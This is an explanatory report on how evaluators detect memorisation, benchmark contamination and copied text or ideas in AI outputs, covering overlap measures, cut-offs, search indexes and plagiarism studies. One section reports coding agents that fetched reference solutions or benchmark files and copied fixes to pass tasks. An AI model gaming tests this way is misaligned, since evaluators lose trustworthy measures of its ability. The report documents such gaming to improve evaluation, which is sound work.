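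The comparison also identifies methods that can't show memorisation. When Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat text included in the prompt, it repeated training text and new text equally well. An earlier method had counted a saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorised because a short, specially optimised prompt could produce it. The same method also produced a 2026 statement by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, made long after the model's training. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky saying, but producing it with this method isn't evidence that it did.

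Cooper and colleagues argue, against Liu and colleagues, that a passage with near-duplicates in the training data isn't new to the model, so reciting it is still memorisation. They make the same complaint about Morris and colleagues, who had removed duplicates but perhaps not all the near-duplicates. They add that one method's failure doesn't discredit evidence from another method with proper controls.

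All three groups agree that a match alone doesn't show memorization. Liu and colleagues traced the surviving passages to near-duplicates, and Morris and colleagues' formula compares a model with a reference model. The groups differ mainly on what counts as having been in the training data. Cooper and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for grading, because if a model recites a proof, it hardly matters to the evaluator whether the model learned it from the original paper or from a lecture handout with two words changed.

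However, their method has limits as evidence about grades. It needs the model's probabilities, which companies often don't disclose, and good controls don't always exist. For example, there will be no new book by Conan Doyle to compare with his Sherlock Holmes stories. A passage that the test doesn't count as memorised may still be in the model's memory, since another prompt might bring it out. Memorised text may also never appear in an answer. By comparison with a newer book by the same author, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

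### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may pass a test by finding the answers online, without having the ability or remembering the answers. Wang and colleagues studied this problem, called search-time contamination, by running an AI research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. Earlier work by Han and colleagues had checked only whether agents opened pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets. Wang and colleagues used a model to judge whether a page revealed the answer, and also found answers on exam-preparation sites and forums.

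The agent came across the answers to about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test that many websites have copied, but to fewer than 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. On three of the tests, it got 96% to 98% of the questions right once it had found the answer. On MedXpertQA it got only 73% of the 22 questions whose answers it had found, so finding a leaked answer doesn't guarantee that the agent will respond correctly.

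Wang and colleagues nevertheless estimate that leaked questions inflated overall scores by no more than 4%. One reason may be that the agent could answer many of them anyway. On MedQA, an older test based on medical licensing exams, it scored 89.0% without web search and 91.3% with it. The estimate assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the others, which is doubtful if websites tend to copy standard exam questions. Another agent, Google's Gemini Deep Research, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

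Coding agents can also copy answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models working on SWE-bench Verified found the human programmers' fix in the project's later history and copied it verbatim. In other cases the issue spelled out the fix, so the model only had to copy it from the question. The paper describes this as arguably allowable, though it makes the task trivial.

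Banning web access would prevent the copying but would also change the test, because programmers look things up all the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, instead uses a grading rule based on what the agent obtained. An agent that reads a library's documentation and then writes its own solution passes. An agent that retrieves the reference solution or the expected output fails, even if it rewrites the text in its own words or also does real work. A search that finds nothing doesn't count against the agent. The rule makes an exception for tasks that ask the agent to reproduce or measure something public, since reading the original may then be the intended work.

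*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 2,300 successful attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The judge could search the full log of the agent's actions, the task files and the reference solution. It flagged 17 attempts as cheating, but only four of them used answers from outside. In three of those, the task was to fix a bug in the OCaml programming language, and the agent downloaded the official source code and copied the one-line fix from it. In the fourth, the agent downloaded the benchmark's own files and read the solution.

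Four in 2,300 is reassuring, but Bhandari and colleagues report no human check of the attempts the judge cleared, so the true number could be higher. The rule also covers only what the agent fetched. An agent that had memorised the OCaml fix in training could write the same line without fetching anything, and the log would contain nothing to flag.

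## How is near-verbatim copying measured when the source is known?

An evaluator who has both an answer and its source text can measure their overlap with a short program, without a judge. The difficulty is that the common measures respond to different edits, so they can disagree sharply about the same two texts. This constructed pair shows by how much:

- Source: "the old lighthouse keeper counted the ships every night before he slept"
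- Copy: "the old lighthouse keeper tallied the ships every night before he rested"

A human reader immediately sees that the second sentence is the first with two words swapped, but its score ranges from 0 to 0.86 depending on the measure.

| Measure | Score for the pair | An edit that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | Any change |
| Shared five-word runs | 2 of 8, or 0.25 | Replacing every fifth word |
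| BLEU | 0.63 | Spreading small changes evenly |
| Longest shared run | 6 of 12 words, or 0.50 | Replacing a word here and there |
| Longest common subsequence (ROUGE-L) | 10 of 12 words, or 0.83 | Reordering the text |
| Edit distance | 2 words, or a similarity of 0.83 | Reordering the text |
| Jaccard similarity of five-word runs | 0.14 | Replacing every fifth word |
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 0.86 | Replacing most words with synonyms |

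### Measures that need unbroken runs

Exact match is 1 if the texts are identical and 0 otherwise. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a framework for assessing copyright infringement under EU law, uses a looser version that returns 1 if the whole source passage appears anywhere in the output. An answer with extra text around the passage still scores 1, but changing one word of the passage gives a 0.

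An n-gram measure calculates the fraction of n-word runs in the answer that also occur in the source. A 12-word sentence has eight five-word runs. The changed word "tallied" is in the first five and "rested" is in the last, so only two match the source. Because one changed word can prevent up to five runs from matching, replacing every fifth word in a long passage leaves no matches, even though 80% of the words are unchanged. Shorter runs survive editing better (6 of the 10 three-word runs match here), but unrelated texts are also more likely to share them.

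BLEU combines four run lengths. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of one-word to four-word runs that match, then:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty applies only if the output is shorter than the reference. For the lighthouse pair, the four shares are 10/12, 8/11, 6/10 and 4/9, and their geometric mean is 0.63.

The longest shared run, also called the longest common substring, is the longest unbroken sequence of words that appears in both texts. In the pair, it is "the ships every night before he". A long run is good evidence of copying because two writers rarely produce one independently, but replacing a single word in the middle cuts the run in half.

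### Measures that allow gaps

A common subsequence is a list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. The longest one in the pair leaves out only the two swapped words. ROUGE-L divides its length by the length of the source to get recall (R) and by the length of the answer to get precision (P), then usually combines the two:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

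With β set to 1, recall and precision count equally. Both are 10/12 here, and so is the result.

*Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025), a study of how legal texts quote one another, describes ROUGE-L as well suited to detecting paraphrases because it tolerates gaps, but this holds only for paraphrases that keep the source's order. If a writer moves "every night before he slept" to the front of the lighthouse sentence and changes nothing else, ROUGE-L falls to 7/12, or 0.58, which is lower than the score for the version with two new words.

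Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. To compare texts of different lengths, evaluators often convert it into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

The copy is two word replacements away from the source, for a similarity of 0.83. In characters, the distance is 10 and the similarity is 0.86. Moving the clause to the front takes ten word edits and lowers the word-level similarity to 0.17, a larger drop than reordering causes in ROUGE-L.

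Hamming distance, a simpler measure, counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It works for replacements but not for insertions. If the copy inserts "very" to read "the very old lighthouse keeper counted..." and drops the last word, every word after the first is one place out, so the Hamming distance is 11, while the edit distance is 2.

### Measures that ignore position

Jaccard similarity treats each text as a set of items, such as five-word runs, and ignores where they occur:

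Jaccard similarity = items in both sets ÷ items in either set

The lighthouse sentences have eight five-word runs each and share two, so there are 14 different runs and the similarity is 2/14, or 0.14. With three-word runs, they share six of 14 different runs, so the similarity is 0.43. The similarity is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the run length.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity from much less data. A hash function assigns each run a number that looks random but is always the same for that run, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. Each of the 14 runs is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two texts' smallest numbers match only if that run is one of the two they share, so the chance of a match is 2/14, which is the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions and reports the fraction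 that produce a match, with a typical error of about 0.035 for this pair. This saves nothing for two short texts, but it helps when the source is unknown and an evaluator must compare an answer with millions of documents.

Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers, u and v, by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The numbers can be simple word counts, which give a score of 12/14, or 0.86, for the pair. *AI Safety*, Savine's 2024 thesis on memorisation in models trained on medical text, describes a version that gives rare words more weight. That would probably lower the pair's score, since much of the agreement comes from "the". Both versions ignore word order, so a scrambled copy scores 1.

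Embedding similarity applies the same formula to numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of the whole text. The score depends on the model, but swapping "counted" for "tallied" should barely change it. Embeddings are therefore useful for finding reworded copies that share few runs with their source. But a high score is poor proof of copying, because two honest summaries of the same article also have similar meanings. An evaluator can also miss one copied sentence in a long answer, since the numbers describe the answer as a whole.

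### Share of the answer or share of the source

Suppose a 200-word answer takes 100 words from a 10,000-word article. The copied words are 50% of the answer but only 1% of the article. The share of the source matters when assessing how much of a book a model can reproduce. For grading, the share of the answer is usually more informative because it shows how much of the answer the model copied. Savine's formula divides the length of the longest shared run by the length of the shorter text, so a one-sentence answer copied from a long document gets the maximum overlap score.

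*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), a study of how models imitate authors, reports the share of the generated text's characters that are in verbatim stretches of at least 25 characters. The lighthouse copy has two such stretches. The first is "the old lighthouse keeper" plus the space after it, which is 26 characters. The second is 35 characters and starts with the "ed" that "counted" and "tallied" share. Together they cover 61 of 72 characters, or 85%. The share would be 49% with a minimum of 30 characters and zero with a minimum of 36.

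### Matching blocks in long texts

Exact match and longest shared run are awkward for comparing a very long output with a whole book. Exact match fails if a single comma differs, and the longest shared run counts only one stretch of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a procedure that finds many matching stretches and joins those that belong together.

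Their program first removes differences that come from formatting. It converts both texts to lower case, standardises quotation marks and dashes, and deletes the underscores that mark italics in some digital books. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the longest run of words that both texts share, then searches the text on either side of that run in the same way until nothing more matches. Each run is a block.
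2. It merges neighbouring blocks if there are no more than two unmatched words between them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word.
3. It discards blocks with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. It merges the remaining blocks again under looser limits: gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three.
5. It discards blocks with fewer than 100 matching words.
6. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left.

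The final score, near-verbatim recall, is this total divided by the number of words in the book. The total excludes words in the gaps. In a passage from *Frankenstein*, for example, six blocks merged into one with 141 matching words. Including the gaps would have raised the count to 150.

On the lighthouse pair, the program would first find "the ships every night before he" and then, to its left, "the old lighthouse keeper". One word separates them in each text, so they would merge into a block of ten matching words. The next step would discard that block, so the score would be zero.

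The same kind of editing doesn't hide a longer copy. If someone replaces every sixth word of a 120-word passage, the copy matches the source in runs of only five words. But the gaps between them are one word long, so the program merges the runs into a single block of 100 matching words, just enough to count.

The program discards short blocks because they are often coincidences. Any two long English texts share many short phrases, and a single "the" can fall in the same place in both. If the program merged blocks under the looser limits straight away, it could join these coincidences into what looked like a copied passage, so it discards short blocks between the two merges. In a comparison with *The Da Vinci Code*, the first step found several matching blocks, but the program discarded them all because they were too short.

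Earlier studies commonly required an exact match of 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Ahmed and colleagues tried several settings and found that lower minimums would also have been reasonable. They chose the strictest setting because they wanted to show that the models had memorised the books, and they preferred missing some copied text to counting coincidental matches.

That choice means the procedure can miss copying that matters for grading. If someone replaces three consecutive words after every 19, step 2 cannot merge the 19-word blocks and step 3 discards them all, although 86% of the words are copied. The procedure can also miss copied passages that appear in a different order from the source. Most importantly, an answer of fewer than 100 words always scores zero, so an evaluator who grades short answers would need much lower minimums.

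### Why cut-offs differ

To turn a score into a verdict, an evaluator needs a cut-off, and recent studies set theirs for different reasons.

For code, Meeus and colleagues counted a function as near-verbatim if its BLEU score was at least 0.75. They took this threshold from a 2023 study of ordinary language by Ippolito and colleagues, so it is a convention and not a limit derived from code. Renaming every variable in a program breaks many runs of matching text without changing what the program does. The restructured function described earlier, with fixed values for particular cities, had a BLEU score of only 0.26.

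In a study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. Many of the differences were trivial, such as "honeycomb" for "honey-comb" or a corrected typing error from the digital copy of *The Great Gatsby*. When they tested a large model's single most predictable continuation of each Wikipedia passage, allowing five edits raised the share counted as copies from 0.61% to 1.62%. To check for false alarms, they also tested articles written after the model's training, and the share stayed near zero.

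*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) covers tasks that require a model to select passages from a document and copy them. Since models sometimes alter the passages slightly, the study accepts a match with edits of up to 15% of the output's length, to a maximum of ten tokens. Higher limits took much longer to compute and brought little or no benefit.

The table applies these cut-offs to the lighthouse pair, counting words in place of tokens.

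| Source of the cut-off | Cut-off | Lighthouse pair | Copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues | BLEU of at least 0.75 | 0.63 | No |
| Cooper and colleagues | At most 5 edits in 50 tokens (10%) | 2 in 12 (17%) | No |
| *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* | Edits of at most 15% | 17% | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Blocks of at least 100 words | 10 words | No |

None of the four cut-offs catches the pair, although a human reader would call it a copy. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of these studies used much longer texts, where two changed words would hardly matter. But an evaluator who applies one of these cut-offs to one-sentence answers will have the same problem.

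Even for texts of the right length, two reasonable cut-offs can catch different copies. If a 50-token copy has five replaced tokens, spaced ten apart, the five-edit cut-off catches it, but its BLEU score is about 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 cut-off. If the last six tokens are replaced instead, the copy has too many edits for the first cut-off, but its BLEU score of 0.88 meets the second. This happens because BLEU penalises scattered changes more than clustered ones, while edit distance treats them alike. An evaluator can catch both copies by flagging any answer that meets either cut-off, but this causes more false alarms.

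### Matches that are not copies

A run's length is weaker evidence of copying when its words are common or when the topic requires them. The phrase "on the other hand it is" has six words, as many as the longest run in the lighthouse pair, but two students who have never read each other's essays could easily both write it. Any two essays about the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization might share its name, which is a seven-word run.

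Many programs open files or check inputs with nearly the same code, and this shared code may explain some of the matches that Meeus and colleagues found even with their reference model.

Fixed formats also cause false alarms. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, a report on a family of open Swiss models, tested whether the models could continue passages from Project Gutenberg, a free digital library. Some of the high ROUGE-L scores came from tables, recipe lists and contents pages, where a model that has learned the format can predict much of the text. To exclude such passages, the team used the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total number of tokens. Ordinary 500-token passages had a ratio of about 0.54, while passages at or below 0.4 were mostly structured, repetitive text. The 0.4 limit doesn't carry over to other lengths, because shorter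 texts repeat themselves less; the lighthouse sentence, for example, has a ratio of 0.92.

The same tests show how much overlap to expect without copying. When the larger model continued Gutenberg passages that the team had not added to its training data, its 500-token continuations scored about 0.18 on ROUGE-L against the real text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe this as comparable to the score for unrelated Gutenberg texts. Unrelated texts overlap this way because words like "the" and "of" are so common that any two long passages contain many of them in the same order. The longest shared run averaged only about 1% of the passage, or roughly five tokens. A ROUGE-L score of 0.18 is therefore no sign of copying, but a shared run covering 18% of a 500-token passage would be very hard to explain without it.

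An evaluator can use such a baseline to choose a cut-off. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues do this with the probabilities that a model assigns to texts, but the same ranking works for overlap scores. The evaluator collects N control texts that can't be copies, measures their overlap with the source and decides what rate of false alarms, α, is tolerable. The cut-off is then the Kth-highest control score, where:

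K = α × (N + 1), rounded down

With 99 controls and a tolerable rate of 5%, K is 5, so the evaluator flags only answers that score above the fifth-highest control.

The false-alarm rate holds only if the controls resemble the answers under test in everything except copying. For the fable task, stories on other subjects would be poor controls, because an honest answer to the prompt may well mention a fox, a crow or cheese. Answers that people wrote to the same prompt under supervision would be better. The rate also applies to each answer separately, so a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms among 1,000 honest answers. A human should therefore read the flagged answers before anyone marks them as wrong.

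Controls can contain copied text. Cooper and colleagues' control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent novel by the same author. It repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen in training, so they removed the quotations before setting the threshold. In an overlap test, a control that quotes the source would likewise raise the cut-off, and the test would miss real copies.

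## How is copying found when the source is unknown?

Every overlap measure compares two texts, but an evaluator often has only the answer. A retrieval check searches a corpus or the web for the other text. Current tools can find an exact copy among trillions of words within seconds if the source is in the index. Retrieval checks miss reworded copies more often, mainly because the search doesn't find the source, and copied ideas are even harder to detect.

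In a constructed example, a model has to invent a story and returns a polished tale about a swindler who flatters a locksmith into opening a safe. The evaluator suspects that the tale already exists. A retrieval check then has five steps:

1. The evaluator makes queries from the answer. Some are sentences from the tale, ideally ones with unusual phrases or names. Others describe the plot, such as "thief praises locksmith until he opens safe", in case the model changed the wording.
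2. A program runs each query against a corpus, the web or both.
3. The program ranks the results, perhaps by putting documents that match several queries first, and keeps the top ten or so.
4. The evaluator compares each candidate with the answer, using overlap measures for the wording and a careful reading for the plot.
5. The evaluator decides whether the match is close enough to count as a copy, and whether the task allowed copying.

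If a matching page first appeared after the model wrote its answer, the page can't be the source, and someone may have posted the model's story there. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the source may be somewhere the program didn't search.

### Exact search in indexed text

Reading trillions of words for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index in advance. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), or WIMBD, uses an inverted index, which lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. WIMBD covers several public collections of training text, including C4 and the Pile.

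*Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array instead. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text, and the array puts all the suffixes in alphabetical order. The text "the fox saw the crow" has five:

| Place in the sorted list | Suffix | Position of its first word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crow | 5 |
| 2 | fox saw the crow | 2 |
| 3 | saw the crow | 3 |
| 4 | the crow | 4 |
| 5 | the fox saw the crow | 1 |

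The index stores the text and the numbers in the last column. To find "the fox", a program checks the middle of the sorted list, sees whether the phrase comes earlier or later alphabetically, and keeps halving the list until it reaches the right place. Suffixes that start with the same phrase are always next to each other, so the program finds every occurrence at once. Doubling the corpus adds only one halving. The four corpora that *Infini-gram* covers together have about 5 trillion tokens, so searching them as a single list would take about 42 halvings.

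The drawback is the size of the index. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Infini-gram mini* that WIMBD's index is about twice as large as the text it covers, and infini-gram's is about six times as large. Their own tool uses a compressed relative of the suffix array that is only 44% as large as the text. This allowed them to index 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots of the web from January to March 2025. But the compressed index is slower to search, and counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character query can take up to 25 seconds.

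Even this index covers a small part of the web. The three snapshots total 28 terabytes, while Xu and colleagues put the whole of Common Crawl at about 1,000 terabytes. The index can't include pages that first appeared after March 2025.

They used the tool to look for test questions in web text. It cuts each question into overlapping 50-character strings and calculates the share that occur in the corpus. They call a question "dirty" if the share is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is at least 20% but less than 80%, and "clean" if it is lower. Of the 24 tests they examined, 12 had a non-trivial share of contaminated questions. In one corpus, about 40% of the questions in the reading test SQuAD were contaminated.

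An evaluator could apply the same rule to answers, but it catches only copies that have been edited very little. The copy of the lighthouse sentence in the previous section would count as clean, because its longest unchanged stretch is only 35 characters.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for tracing a model's answers to its training data. The tool works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For the largest of the three models covered, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool first finds the longest runs in the answer that occur word for word in the data. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which are the least likely to be coincidences. Long runs and rare words give lower products. For an average answer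 of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23 runs. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each run, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool found the story's sentence "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match doesn't prove that the model learned the sentence from that document, because the sentence is common enough to have many possible sources. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the tool's results as evidence of cause.

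A match in OLMoTrace can't continue past a full stop, so a copied page shows up as a series of matching sentences, and the evaluator has to notice that they all lead to the same document. If the copier also replaced a word in every sentence, only fragments of each sentence match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Longer passages contain more renamed items, which break them into short fragments that many other programs share.

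Evaluators can't search the training data of most commercial models because the developers haven't published it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that users therefore can't reliably tell whether a passage is a synthesis, a paraphrase of one source or a combination of a few. Evaluators can partly make up for this by searching public corpora such as Common Crawl. A match shows that the text existed, which is often enough to reject a supposedly new story, though it doesn't prove that the model trained on that page.

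### Search that allows for rewording

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) adapts the suffix array to find near-verbatim copies. It uses word embeddings to accept words close in meaning to those in the query. It also allows a few added or missing words, with a smaller penalty for words like "the". The score for a whole phrase stays close to that of its worst-matching word. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62.

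A query can have too many variants to look up one by one. If each word in a ten-word query had 20 acceptable versions, there would be about 10 trillion combinations. The program avoids this by building the phrase one word at a time and dropping every beginning that doesn't occur in the corpus. Most combinations are dropped after two or three words. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. Yoneda and colleagues used the program to find contaminated test questions that exact search had missed.

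This kind of search should find a fable in which a magpie replaces a crow, because the two words have similar meanings. But it follows the word order of the query, so it would probably miss a sentence that someone had completely restructured.

Embedding search ignores word order and returns the documents or passages whose overall meaning is closest to the query's. Embedding a large corpus takes a lot of computation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3. It embedded all the data from the later training stages but only a random 1% of the pretraining data. A document that occurs once in the pretraining data has a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample, and one with 100 copies has a 63% chance. The study still found word-for-word copies of several puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic test. Most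 of the other close matches for that test were much easier puzzles of the same type.

A 2026 contest, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared keyword and embedding search on reworded text. The organisers told language models to merge two to four real scientific papers into one new paper and to paraphrase as they did so. Six teams then tried to find the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of 100,000. The table shows what share of the sources appeared in the first 10 and first 100 results.

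| Method | First 10 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning system (keywords and embeddings, one sentence at a time) | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| Keywords, whole paper as the query | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embeddings, whole paper as the query | 44.5% | 72.6% |

The keyword method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. It beat embeddings, probably because technical terms tend to survive paraphrasing. Stories have fewer such terms, so BM25 may work less well on a reworded fable.

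The winning team also tested single sentences, passages of up to ten sentences, and the whole paper as queries, and single sentences worked best. A whole paper mixes material from several sources, while one sentence usually leads to one of them.

Reordering search results can make them worse. Another team's search put 64.8% of the sources in its first ten results. When the team used a second model to reorder the candidates, the share fell to 56.5%. Combining the new order with the original scores raised it to 67.1%.

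The winning result is probably better than an evaluator could expect in practice. Every source was in the collection, and the organisers had removed generated papers that no longer had recoverable traces of their sources. They also produced 543 papers without this screening and tested four teams' programs on them, but not the winner's. The best of the four found 79.7% of the sources in its first ten results. Greiner-Petter and colleagues question whether some of the unscreened papers retain enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

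Web search can find recent pages that no research index contains, but it gives the evaluator less control. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial search engines may leave out results for efficiency or profit. Search engines also can't return pages they never indexed. The same query may bring up different pages a month later, so an evaluator who relies on web search should keep a copy of any match.

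### Telling experts to look for copying

Human experts can recognise a reworded method that a program would miss, but they may need a reason to look for it. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to presume plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents and search for existing work that resembled each one.

An AI research agent wrote 36 of the documents for the study. Twelve experts each received five proposals and assessed the three closest to their own field, often spending more than an hour on one. Two experts assessed the other 14 documents, which were examples published by earlier projects. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 5 meant the method matched an existing one step by step, a 4 meant it borrowed substantially from earlier work, and a 1 meant it was completely new.

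Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the suspected sources and adjusted the scores based on their replies. These researchers confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). With unconfirmed claims included, the total was 18 (36%). According to the published abstract, another 32% of the documents partly overlapped with earlier work. Only two documents received a 1.

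Reviewers in one of the earlier projects, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), had missed the paper behind the "Semantic Resonance" proposal. That the paper was found later suggests that the instruction helps, but it doesn't show by how much, because the two groups were different people with different tasks and amounts of time. A proper comparison would randomly assign the same documents to experts with and without the instruction. No published study appears to have done this.

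Several peer reviewers raised the objection of confirmation bias, since people who expect plagiarism may see it in ordinary similarities. One reviewer asked for a control group of human-written papers. Gupta and Pruthi replied by comparing the task to finding bugs in a program. Someone who assumes there are bugs will find more of them, and others can then check whether each one is real. The source papers' authors did this checking for the copied documents.

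When the source authors checked the experts' scores, they lowered the score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by at least two points in another 22.2%. In their opinion, then, the experts had overstated the copying in more than half of cases, but the 24% already takes these corrections into account. One reviewer remained unconvinced and wanted two or three independent assessments of each document.

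Gupta and Pruthi consider 24% a lower bound because one expert can easily miss a source, and the source authors saw only the documents that an expert had already flagged. However, the source authors knew what was suspected, so they weren't entirely independent. Gupta himself assessed ten of the published examples and initially gave six a 4 or 5, so up to half of the 12 confirmed cases may come from someone with a stake in the result.

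The sample was also small and not random. Of the 50 documents, 40 came from a single type of agent, and the experts chose which proposals to assess. Even in a random sample, 12 out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate of about 14% to 37%.

Instead of using a control group, Gupta and Pruthi had a model extract plagiarism accusations from existing peer reviews of 990 human-written papers. Depending on the conference, reviewers described serious copying in 0.8% to 6.3% of papers. This is a poor comparison with the 24%, because nobody had told those reviewers to presume plagiarism. If the instruction matters as much as Gupta and Pruthi argue, the same reviewers would have found more copying if they had received it.

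By contrast, a later study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), found that every set of AI proposals repeated earlier literature less than human papers did. It compared proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with human papers from 2026, using 1,136 documents in each set. A model judged whether the closest earlier papers already contained a document's problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The difference between AI and human documents was largest for approaches and research plans.

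The two results don't necessarily conflict. *IdeaTaste* used a newer model, and its judge compared each document only with the nearest papers in a fixed corpus. It also measured repetition, so a human paper that extends a known method and cites it would count as overlapping, while Gupta and Pruthi looked for borrowing without credit. *IdeaTaste* cautions that less overlap doesn't make the AI proposals more original than the published work.

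### How much automatic detectors miss

In a separate experiment, Gupta and Pruthi tested whether programs could replace the experts. They had a model write 480 proposals, each deliberately paraphrasing one existing paper. A GPT model and a Claude model then had to detect the plagiarism. In one version, the prompt included the source paper, while in another the models had to find it through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers.

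With the source in the prompt, the two models caught 88.8% and 89.0% of the copies. When they had to find it, the rates fell to 51.3% and 68.5%. If a model compares texts equally well once it has found the right one, dividing the second rate by the first gives the success rate of the search:

51.3 ÷ 88.8 = 58% and 68.5 ÷ 89.0 = 77%

These estimates are rough. The search did worse than estimated if a model flagged some copies because they resembled other papers, and better if a long list of candidates made a model overlook the real source. Either way, both models lost more copies in the search than in the comparison.

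Two existing products did much worse. OpenScholar, which answers questions from scientific literature, and Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use, each caught none of 36 documents. A detector with a true success rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of catching none, so their rates on this kind of text are probably below 8%. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising if it relied on shared wording, because the proposals were paraphrases.

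The experiment didn't measure false alarms. All 480 proposals were copies, so a program that labelled every document as plagiarised would have scored 100%. The PAN contest didn't measure them either, since each of its papers had known sources and the teams only had to rank candidates.

Suppose that 240 of 1,000 documents are copies, as in the expert study, and that a detector catches 68.5% of them, or about 164. If it also flags 5% of the other 760 documents, that adds 38 false alarms, and about four in five of its flags are right. If it flags 20% of them, that adds 152 false alarms, and only about half of its flags are right. The published results don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

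A clean result wouldn't prove that a document is original either. Even if the same detector never raised a false alarm, it would miss 76 of the 240 copies, and those 76 would make up about 9% of the 836 documents it cleared.

The PAN winner's 85.4% suggests that search has improved, but it isn't directly comparable with the 58% and 77%. The winner searched a collection of 100,000 papers that contained every source. Its score is the share of sources that appeared in the results, and no one judged whether a paper was plagiarised.

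Better search may not lead to better verdicts. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judged whether research ideas were novel. On a mixture of human and AI-generated ideas, giving the judges the abstracts of five related papers changed the scores of five judges by no more than two points out of 100, and the sixth gained about five. The less novel ideas weren't deliberate copies, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would respond to the actual source. An abstract may also leave out the details that would reveal borrowing.

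The wording of the instructions affects models too. When Sternlicht and colleagues told model judges that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, verdicts changed on more than half of the pairs in some cases. An evaluator who tells a model to presume plagiarism should therefore test it on documents known to be original.

### Why copied ideas are harder to find

Language models make rewording easy. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, an associate editor of a scientific journal describes more than 20 submissions that turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods and even tables closely followed the originals, but their text similarity was abnormally low. According to a commentary summarised in Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing*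 (2026), copied wording is becoming less of a problem, while copied ideas remain difficult to detect.

Copying from an unknown source is hard to find partly because it is hard to know what to search for. The "Semantic Resonance" proposal has a model solve a problem several times, links the attempts that support one another in a "resonance graph", and estimates the model's uncertainty from how well connected the graph is. A search for "semantic resonance" would be of little use if the original paper never used the term. The evaluator has to understand the proposal well enough to write a query that describes its mechanism in neutral words.

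The comparison is also harder, because any two methods look alike if the description is general enough. "Ask several times and see whether the answers agree" describes many ways of measuring uncertainty, and sharing that much with an earlier paper is hardly plagiarism. Sharing the graph, the way of linking the attempts and the formula for the final score is much more suspicious. Someone has to decide where between these two cases plagiarism begins. The source authors often changed the experts' scores, which shows that informed people draw that line in different places.

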